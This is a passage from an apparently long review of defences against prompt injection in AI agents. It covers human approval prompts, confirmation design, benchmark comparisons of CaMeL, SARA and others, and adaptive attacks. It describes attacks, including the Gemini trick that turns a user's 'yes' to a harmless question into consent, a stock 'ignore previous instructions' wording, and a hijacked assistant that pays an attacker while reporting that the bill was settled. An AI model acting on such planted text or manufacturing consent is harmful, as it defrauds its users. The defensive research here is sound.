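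Anthropic also had a stake in the result, which it published when it announced that auto mode would become the default. But to close the gap, motivation would have to make people more than six times as good at catching dangerous commands. The study is good evidence that routine prompts stop few dangerous commands, but weaker evidence of how many they stop in real projects.

### Users who caught more

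*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports much better results. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

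Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and there were only 18 of them. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants kept finding something to refuse and had a reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers had one planted command to find in a whole session, which is probably closer to ordinary use.

Participants were much more willing to approve some kinds of overreach than others. Among those asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. They seem to have considered how useful or risky an action was, not only whether the task called for it. Some of these approvals aren't clearly mistakes, because a real user who agrees to buy travel insurance has authorised the purchase.

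Another group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant acted. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, and participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable than in a fully randomised study.

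The content of a confirmation prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are correct, so a prompt that names only those gives the user no reason to refuse.

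Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact values, the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
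| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version of the invoice prompt stated that the attachment contained material from raw invoice rows and would be sent to the auditor if the user approved. It was up to the user to compare this with the words "summary totals only".

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of the combined statement over the log is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the problem depended on how several steps were linked, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the combined statement. The statements in this study were always correct, but in a separate test, the software that would have to produce them detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A user would get no warning about the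 rest.

### The case for keeping people involved

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that human participation is indispensable with current models. They examined 59 papers, 26 security plugins and 21 agent products, of which 15 ask for approval while the assistant works. They give five reasons for their position:

1. Users' requests are too imprecise to serve as the standard for checking every action.
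2. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so a better model can't recover it.
3. An attacker who can mislead the assistant's model may be able to mislead the reviewer's model too.
4. A user's direct statement is more reliable than a model's inference about what the user wants.
5. Companies working independently have all kept people involved.

Wang and colleagues also accept that approval as it works now is "broken". A single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts, which turn users into "OK-button machines". They would improve the prompts instead of removing them, and cite browser security warnings as a precedent. Most people ignored the early warnings, and researchers got better results by simplifying the language and showing them less often.

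The fifth reason is the weakest, because a product's popularity doesn't show that its approval prompts work. Wang and colleagues also report that none of the 21 products checks actions against the user's intent. This is hard to reconcile with auto mode, which Anthropic released as a preview in March 2026, before their survey ended in April. The fourth reason holds for a carefully written rule, but a reflexive click is very weak evidence of what the user wants. The third is a fair warning about reviewer models, though Anthropic's testers missed far more dangerous commands than its reviewer did.

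The second reason is the strongest. If a user says "cancel my job" and has two jobs with similar names, a reviewer model can only guess which one they meant. Anthropic's study didn't test this kind of decision, because it used clearly dangerous commands, which are suspect whatever the user intended.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two sides are assessing different things. The evidence suggests that models are better at recognising dangerous commands, and users are better at saying which of several reasonable actions they wanted. The two sides still disagree about who should decide by default. Anthropic lets a model approve most actions and asks the user after repeated blocks. Wang and colleagues would leave the final decision to the user and use models to draft rules and find ambiguities before work begins.

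### A "yes" to a question the user had not heard

Even an attentive user can't refuse a request they don't perceive. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes an attack on Google's voice assistant through messages sent to the victim's phone. When the victim asked Gemini to read out their notifications, the attacker's text entered the prompt along with the genuine messages.

Google had already taken steps against planted instructions that wait for the user to say "yes". Or Yair, the SafeBreach researcher, inferred from trial and error that a check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output to see whether the "yes" made sense. He therefore made Gemini request permission for the attacker's action in a form the user wouldn't hear or understand, along with a harmless question that the user did hear. When the user answered "yes" to the harmless question, the check accepted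 it as consent to the attacker's action.

In demonstrations, Yair used this to open connected windows and save a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory. SafeBreach reported the flaw in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that an improved content classifier had stopped the attacks. The Hacker News reports that the flaw affected only Android and that there is no evidence anyone used it against real victims.

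The attacker had written the request for permission and the user's "yes" was answering something else, but together they looked like consent. In 2018, Amazon's Echo made a similar error without an attacker when it mistook background talk for a confirmation. In both cases, the assistant sought consent through the same channel that had caused the confusion. A dialog drawn by the phone's own software and answered with a tap would have avoided this, as long as planted text could not change the dialog or trigger the button.

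### What makes a confirmation valid

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two general conditions for an approval. An attacker who controls the assistant must not be able to produce the approval, and it must cover exactly the action that runs. In practice, this means a valid confirmation must meet four requirements.

Asking the user to confirm an action requires a channel that untrusted text can't write to, for both the question and the answer. If the assistant writes the question in its chat window, planted text can influence the wording. If the assistant can also mark the answer as "yes", as it can in Considus' mail software, the user may never see the question.

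The confirmation also has to name the real recipient and effect. Trusted software should take these from the tool call rather than from the assistant's description of it. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email a report to their boss, and the compromised assistant adds a hidden copy to an outsider but leaves it out of the description. The researchers had 15 language models act as approvers. All approved the email when they saw only the description, and all refused it when they saw a card that software had generated from the call.

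Across 23 attacks, the card raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those cases, the figure would be about 2%. Kodathala and colleagues tested only language models and simulated users, so the results don't show how many attacks people would catch.

Their simulations also suggest hiding the assistant's own explanation. When the simulated user trusted any explanation on the screen, attacks succeeded 54% of the time even with an accurate card beside it. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

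Each approval should cover one action and then expire. Otherwise an attacker could wait for a legitimate approval and reuse it.

Finally, any relevant change to an action must void the user's approval. Kodathala and colleagues could measure whether an action could change between approval and execution in eight assistant frameworks, and in four of them it could. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a browser safeguard that compares the approved payee and amount with the values about to leave the browser. The safeguard ignores differences in spacing or capital letters, but if the payee or amount is different, it stops the payment and asks for approval again.

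An approval can become invalid when circumstances change, even if the action stays the same. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a user approves payment of an invoice, and the company then blocks the vendor. The old approval should no longer count, even though the invoice number and amount are unchanged. Approval of a script should likewise lapse if another file that the script uses has changed, so *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) ties the approval to the files the script uses as well as to the script itself.

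A valid request to email the quarterly report would show Alice's full address, a notice that there are no other recipients, and the version of the file. The user's tap would permit only that email. If the assistant then attached a different version, the software would have to ask again.

A confirmation can meet all four requirements and still fail to prevent harm. In the Doctor John case, where a planted line supplies an attacker's address, the card would accurately show that address, and the user would have to recognise that it was wrong. A note that the user has never paid this address before would help, and Kodathala and colleagues' system adds such a note for new recipients.

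An attacker can also keep asking for confirmation until the user agrees. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven frameworks, and none limited the number of requests. Their own system allows one pending request per session and locks the assistant out after three refusals. In simulations, these limits cut the success rate of repeated requests from 100% to between 45% and 60%, which still leaves a large risk if the user is inattentive.

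### The European rule for payments

European rules for online payments already include some of these requirements. According to Kodathala and colleagues' summary, the code that approves a payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. A thief who obtains a code for a €40 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €4,000 to someone else.

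The rule works well for payments because the amount and the payee determine most of what can go wrong. Other actions have more details that matter:

| | Online payment | Emailing the quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| The user must see | The amount and the payee | Every recipient, the file and its version, and the message |
| The approval covers | That payment | That email, sent once |
| A new approval is necessary if | The amount or payee changes | Any recipient, the file or the message changes |

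Kodathala and colleagues tested the effect of copying the payment rule too literally. In one simulation, attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the approval screen showed only a payee and an amount, compared with 6% when it showed the full action. The missing details included an email's subject, its text and any extra recipients. Users can judge only the details on the screen, even though software can tie their approval to every detail of an action.

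### When asking is worth the interruption

A simple calculation shows when a confirmation is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the user doesn't want the action, and *H* the harm if it runs anyway. When asked, the user catches a share *d* of unwanted actions. The cost of asking, *c*, includes the user's time and the occasional refusal of an action they wanted. The expected costs are:

Run without asking: *pH*

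Ask first: *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H*

Asking is cheaper when:

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

The left-hand side is the expected harm that asking prevents. In the table below, the values of *p* and *H* are invented, and asking costs $0.50. An attentive user catches 60% of unwanted actions, close to the result for Yan's participants who were asked to approve every action. An inattentive user catches 14%, close to the result for Anthropic's testers.

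| Action | *p* | *H* | Prevented by asking an attentive user | Prevented by asking an inattentive user | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty a build folder that the next build recreates | 1% | $2 | $0.01 | Under $0.01 | Run |
| Email the report to the only Alice in the contacts | 0.5% | $200 | $0.60 | $0.14 | Ask only the attentive user |
| Email the report when there are two Alices | 30% | $200 | $36 | $8.40 | Ask |
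| Pay $5,000 into a new account | 2% | $5,000 | $60 | $14 | Ask |

The two emails could do the same harm, but the second is much more likely to be wrong. A system that asks before every email treats them the same. The wording of the question also matters. A user can approve "Send to Alice?" without noticing which Alice the assistant has chosen, whereas answering "Which Alice?" requires the user to choose one.

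Even if the assistant asks before making the $5,000 payment, the remaining expected loss is $40 with the attentive user and $86 with the inattentive one. If users could make the payment themselves for $5 worth of effort, it would be cheaper for the assistant to refuse than to ask. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) therefore treats refusal as a third option alongside running the action and asking. A stronger confirmation, such as having the user enter the payee's details, could also work if it raised *d* enough.

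Each unnecessary prompt may also make later prompts less effective. Suppose that 50 prompts reduce the share of unwanted actions a user catches from 17% to 5%, as the figures for Anthropic's testers might suggest. Asking about the $5,000 payment would then prevent $5 of expected harm instead of $17. Spread over the 50 earlier prompts, the lost $12 comes to $0.24 each, which adds almost half to the assumed cost of asking. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests a direct way to control this, which is to give the assistant a fixed number of questions to use where the answers are most useful.

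The rule also doesn't account for the time spent redoing work. If an assistant goes wrong at the second of ten steps and asks only at the end, the user has to find the mistake and the assistant has to repeat everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places confirmations where they should save the most time. In the study, 81% of participants preferred these intermediate confirmations to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

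An assistant can't know *p* and *H* exactly, but earlier checks can provide rough estimates. An address from an unknown source or a request that could refer to either of two people raises *p*, and an irreversible effect raises *H*. If fixed rules or a reviewer model can reliably decide whether an action should run, the user's answer adds little. Confirmation is most useful when these checks have identified a specific question that the user can answer.

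### Official guidance and standing permissions

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, also recommends asking for approval selectively. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, it warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", while sending none leaves the assistant with unlimited autonomy. As a baseline, it suggests that read-only operations run without approval, low-risk changes need one person's approval, and payments, deletions and outside communications need stricter approval, possibly from several people or through a separate channel.

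These levels mainly reflect *H*. AWS also recommends considering signals such as unusual timing or recent anomalies, which relate more to *p*. The guidance is for companies that can assign staff to review requests, and a personal assistant that followed it literally could ask the user to confirm every calendar entry. The rule for reading is also too permissive when a web request can send private data to an outsider.

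AWS says that fixed rules should ultimately determine an action's risk level, because planted text could cause a language model to classify a dangerous action as harmless. But whoever writes those rules must first work out what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to tools, makes this harder. Yan points out that assistants can discover new tools while they work, and that no central authority verifies that the tools' descriptions are complete. Yan had a language model sort tools by their likely consequences, then simulated a rule that blocked one kind of action at a time. The rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed, even though none of the descriptions was deliberately misleading.

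A standing permission lets the user approve a type of action once, which can reduce the number of prompts. AWS advises limiting each permission to a particular command, type of input or resource, and making it easy to revoke. Users often grant much broader permissions. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands automatically, and that most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

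A narrower permission might let the assistant send Alice the quarterly report four times a year, with the recipient and folder fixed. Even a permission this narrow shifts the risk to the moment the user grants it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an assistant that tries to extend a permission to a new recipient. Offering a careless user the option to "allow similar" actions raised the attack success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

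The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system blocks the action. A personal assistant working overnight usually has no other reviewer, so if it finds two contacts named Alice, it should hold the email until morning and continue with work that doesn't depend on the user's answer.

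## How much of the gap closes in tests

Researchers usually report results for different tasks, models and attacks, so their figures rarely show which defence works better. A fair comparison tests every defence against the same attacks on the same assistant. The SARA paper, published in August 2026, makes such a comparison on two test suites, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. SARA is a defence that checks the goal, history and arguments of a proposed call.

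### The two suites

AgentDojo has four settings (banking, chat, office work and travel). Each has user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and attack tasks, such as sending money to an outside account. The attacker's text is in something the assistant reads while doing the user task. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attack task in the same setting, so banking's 16 user tasks and 9 attack tasks give 144 cases.

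The suite scores the user's task and the attacker's task separately, so an assistant that pays the bill and also pays the attacker succeeds at both. Researchers therefore report utility under attack, the share of users' tasks that the assistant completes when planted text is present, as well as benign utility and the attack success rate.

An assistant can plan most AgentDojo tasks before it reads anything. Paying a bill, for example, takes the same two steps whatever the bill says: reading the file and sending the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan as it goes. It introduces 60 tasks designed to test that ability. They take an average of 7.1 steps and offer an average of 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Every task also requires the assistant to follow at least one helpful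 instruction from an outside source.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy a keyboard. The shop's checkout page says to log in first, and the shop then emails a one-time code. The request doesn't mention logging in or reading email, so a defence that chooses the tools in advance might remove the email tool. A filter that deletes every instruction would delete the one to log in. According to *APEX* (2026), defences that fix a plan in advance must either refuse such a step and fail the task, or judge the step against context that the attacker has shaped.

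Li and colleagues measured how much defences reduced the share of AgentDyn's tasks that GPT-4o completed. It completed 53% with no defence, 30% with DRIFT (which starts from a plan and has a model judge departures from it), 8% with a filter on tools, and none with CaMeL. With two detectors, PIGuard and ProtectAI, it completed 10% and none, respectively. Attacks seldom succeeded against any of these five defences, but that is weak evidence of security, because an assistant that can do hardly anything for its user can't do much for an attacker either.

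### Eleven setups compared

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* compares an undefended assistant with ten defences. A detector and spotlighting act on the input. Tool Filter removes tools that the request doesn't seem to need, while IPIGuard and CaMeL fix the course of the task in advance. MELON and AttriGuard test what caused a call, and ClawGuard, AIRGuard and SARA check whether the assistant has the authority to make it. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

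| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.28% | 87.68% | 30.91% | 78.96% |
| Detector | 5.84% | 47.10% | 5.17% | 30.50% |
| Spotlighting | 26.16% | 86.23% | 22.97% | 75.18% |
| Tool Filter | 1.62% | 39.49% | 1.10% | 24.35% |
| IPIGuard | 2.58% | 72.46% | 1.19% | 36.88% |
| CaMeL | 0.28% | 71.74% | 0.21% | 49.41% |
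| MELON | 0.71% | 80.43% | 0.48% | 58.63% |
| AttriGuard | 0.68% | 80.43% | 1.17% | 64.30% |
| ClawGuard | 7.00% | 84.06% | 6.56% | 65.48% |
| AIRGuard | 27.01% | 79.35% | 25.62% | 67.85% |
| SARA | 0.62% | 81.16% | 0.63% | 67.14% |

On AgentDyn, spotlighting cut the attack success rate by about a quarter, SARA by 98%, and CaMeL by 99%. CaMeL lowered benign utility by 30 percentage points, compared with 12 for SARA. On these figures, a well-designed check on actions closes nearly all of the gap that spotlighting leaves.

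Attackers can still disrupt users' work even when few attacks succeed. On AgentDyn, only 0.48% of attacks succeeded against MELON, but the assistant completed just 37% of users' tasks while under attack, compared with 59% with no defence and 65% with SARA.

Two of the runtime checks did much worse than the others. ClawGuard, which derives rules for the whole task from the user's request, let through about ten times as many attacks as SARA. AIRGuard, which weighs the authority behind each step, the trust in its source and target, and the risk across several steps, did worse than spotlighting. SARA's designers think such limits can miss an unauthorised detail in a call that otherwise fits the task. They credit SARA's better results to combining checks on each value with a record of proposals found in outside text and a history of successful calls.

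This explanation is plausible for ClawGuard. With GPT-4o-mini, it let through 4.3% to 4.5% of attacks, not far above the 2.5% to 3.4% that SARA let through with either its argument check or its record of proposed actions removed. But the explanation can't fully account for AIRGuard's result. With the same model, AIRGuard let through more than 13% of attacks, compared with 16% for an undefended assistant. Removing any single part of SARA didn't make nearly that much difference. AIRGuard may also have had too little evidence to judge from, because its model calls on AgentDyn had only about 250 tokens of input each, compared with about 3,600 for SARA's. SARA's designers say they followed each rival's official implementation, but a result this poor would be worth repeating with help from AIRGuard's developers.

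### What the checks cost

The same paper reports the cost of eight of the setups. These are averages for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn's attack cases:

| Defence | Input tokens | Output tokens | Model calls | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,740 | 280 | 5.6 | 16.07% |
| AIRGuard | 22,240 | 470 | 8.7 | 13.57% |
| MELON | 23,540 | 450 | 11.9 | 0.69% |
| ClawGuard | 27,450 | 320 | 10.2 | 4.29% |
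| CaMeL | 33,430 | 1,630 | 6.0 | 0.12% |
| AttriGuard | 36,620 | 1,820 | 16.0 | 1.02% |
| SARA | 43,610 | 1,280 | 11.5 | 0.17% |
| IPIGuard | 50,660 | 1,030 | 10.1 | 0.71% |

SARA more than doubled the input. About three quarters of the increase comes from its own models, and the rest comes from the assistant, which has to look for another way to finish the task after SARA blocks a call. Runs without an attack should use somewhat less input, since SARA starts its full review only after it finds text that urges an action, although AgentDyn's helpful instructions can also trigger the review.

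Counting tokens per attempted task can make a defence look more efficient than it is if many tasks fail. On AgentLure's ordinary tasks, Liang and colleagues found that IPIGuard used only 19% more tokens per attempted task than their own system, SIEVE. But IPIGuard completed fewer than half of the tasks, and it used 49,903 tokens per completed task, compared with SIEVE's 18,294.

### A small rate over many attempts

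A stranger who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 0.63% chance of getting past SARA, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is:

1 − (1 − 0.0063)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.47

The same calculation for five of the setups, using their AgentDyn rates with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gives:

| Defence | One attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 | Attempts needed for an even chance |
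|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.91% | 98% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| Spotlighting | 22.97% | 93% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| ClawGuard | 6.56% | 49% | 99.9% | 11 |
| SARA | 0.63% | 6% | 47% | 110 |
| CaMeL | 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 330 |

A persistent attacker therefore has to send one extra email to get past Spotlighting, and more than a hundred to get past SARA. That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker could still send that many. A system that alerts the user or ends the session after a few blocked calls would make it harder to keep trying.

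Real attempts are not independent. SARA's 0.63% corresponds to about 33 successes in 5,202 cases. If those same 33 attacks succeed every time and the others never do, resending a failed email achieves nothing, but an attacker who finds one of the 33 can keep reusing it. The expected number of victims doesn't depend on independence. If attackers sent one attempt to each of 10,000 users, with the same average success rate, about 63 would succeed.

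### How far the comparison can be trusted

SARA's designers ran all of these tests themselves, so they had more opportunity to get their own system working well than its rivals.

Their version of AgentDyn has 141 ordinary tasks and 5,202 attack cases, whereas the published suite has 60 and 560. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and four wordings of each published case would make only 2,240. The larger set seems to be easier. Without a defense, GPT-4o-mini completed 65% of the tasks in the larger set but 47% of the published 60 in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). With CaMeL, the two models tested completed 25% and 49% of the larger set, but none of the four models that Li and colleagues tried completed any of the published tasks. SARA's benign utility on the published tasks could therefore be well below 67%.

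GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are small models from 2024 and 2025. SARA's designers also tested SARA on four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. On three of them, at most 0.25% of attacks succeeded on either suite. On the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, 1.6% to 1.8% succeeded. That model also resisted attacks unusually well without SARA, largely because errors in its tool calls often ended its runs before an attack could take effect. On AgentDyn, SARA reduced benign utility by 12 to 13 points on the two largest models.

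Repeating the comparison on the newest models would reveal little unless the attacks changed too. In tests by Ma and colleagues, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases. At that rate, an excellent check and a useless one would produce almost the same results. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models on the attack's wording, so they concentrated on older ones.

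The comparison used four fixed wordings for each attack: an instruction to ignore previous instructions, an imitation of a system message, a supposedly important message, and text presented as advice on using a tool. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) objects to testing checks on actions with fixed attacks and concludes that confidence in these checks is premature.

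### Attackers who adapt to the check

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against an attacker who could revise the planted text six times. The attacker learned only how often each version worked, which is much less than the attackers in the tests by Nasr and colleagues could see. The tests covered AgentDojo's banking, chat and travel tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, four of the defences did clearly worse than against the standard attack:

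| Defence | What it does | Success of the standard attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that look like instructions | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Rewrites tool results without planted instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Removes sentences that look like instructions | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Compares calls with a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |

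With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases. DRIFT, the only one of the four that checks actions, still stopped most attacks, but its failure rate more than doubled. It uses a model to judge whether instructions in the data conflict with the user's task, and an attacker can write text to pass that check.

In Progent, a model derives limits on tool use from the user's request, and code enforces them. Progent let through 7.7% of attacks, and adapting the attack gave no clear advantage over the standard one. CaMeL and ROPE also resisted attacks well. Both track where values came from, which rewording can't change. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, although it reduced benign utility more than any other defence on four of the five models.

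Some of the checks again kept attack success low but sharply reduced utility. DRIFT reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benign utility from 70% to 46%. Progent lowered utility by at most seven points on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn the assistants it protected completed fewer than 7% of their tasks. ROPE was the only defence that combined low attack success with a modest loss of utility on both suites. Several of the researchers who ran these tests, including Ma, also helped design ROPE, so it needs an independent trial.

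These results probably understate what attackers could do to DRIFT and Progent because, to save money, the researchers developed the attacks against versions that used a different supporting model from the one in the final test. More rounds would also help an attacker somewhat. Against PIGuard, the attack success rate rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve.

None of these tests included SARA. Like DRIFT, SARA relies on models to interpret both the request and the text that the assistant reads, so its 0.63% attack success rate would probably rise under adaptive attacks. The closest evidence comes from two similar systems that their own designers tested. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases against SIEVE and 6.6% against AttriGuard. Neither check failed as badly as the filters did, but both rates are far above SARA's 0.63%.

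### How much the user leaves open

Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user's request left to outside text. Some requests specify the action and every detail, such as a change to a stated address. Others specify the action but leave a detail to that text, such as the account number on a bill. The most open requests leave even the choice of action to that text, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list".

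With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43% of fully specified cases, 64% of those with an open detail and 88% of those with an open action. PIGuard closed this gap against the standard attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of fully specified cases and 54% of those with an open action.

DRIFT, Progent and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% in all three groups on AgentDojo. On open requests, DRIFT and Progent often allow only read-only tools, which blocks an attacker's payment but also any payment on the user's own list.

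The evidence on open actions is thin, because only four AgentDojo tasks involve them and the everyday-life tasks in AgentDyn didn't show the same pattern. The pattern does fit the difficulty that plan-based defences have with AgentDyn, since a check has less to compare an action with when the user leaves more open.

### What a perfect intent check would still allow

An intent check tests whether an action matches the user's request. Even if it always interpreted both correctly, it would allow attacks in which the action matches the request.

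A false fact can steer an action that the user asked for. In one test by Ma and colleagues, a user asked an assistant to pay a bill stored in a file that an attacker had altered. PIGuard removed most of a blunt version of the attack but let through an adapted version that looked like an ordinary invoice with a new account number. The assistant paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill. The payment followed the terms in the file, as the user had asked. A careful check might have flagged the payment because its reference disclosed a detail from the user's transaction history, but an attacker who only wanted money could have left that detail out.

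In 36 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks that the researchers used, and in 30 of AgentDyn's 60, the user names the action but outside text supplies at least one detail, which leaves the request open to this kind of attack. As with Doctor John's address, stopping the attack requires a record of past payees or a rule about where the detail came from.

An assistant can give a misleading summary without making a tool call, so a check on calls never runs. Under SARA's definition, an attack succeeds only if a call has a real effect. Suppose planted text leads an assistant to report that a supplier has changed its bank details. If the user believes this and types a request to pay the new account, the user has now explicitly commanded the payment and supplied the account number. The check would find that the payment matches the request. To detect the problem, it would need a record of what the user had just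 read and who could have written it.

The user's own request can also be harmful. A fraudster may persuade someone by phone to have their assistant transfer money, or an employee may ask an assistant to send customer records to a private address. In both cases, the assistant would do what its user wants. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* treats the user's request as trusted. Any check on intent must do the same, because it has no other standard to judge actions by. Preventing such harm requires limits that apply whatever the user says, such as a cap on transfers or a company rule about where customer data may go.

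Finally, a user can hand control to outside text. SARA excludes requests to carry out whatever instructions a source contains, because the source's author would then decide what the assistant does. Liang and colleagues traced 17 of the 19 delegation attacks that beat SIEVE to handoffs, skills and workflows, which are instructions that an assistant is supposed to follow. SIEVE stopped every attack that tried to insert an extra tool call, change an argument or alter a condition. A user can keep some control by adding a limit to the request, such as "do everything on this list, but don't spend any money". The check could then block a payment, but it would have no reason to block a planted request to email a file.
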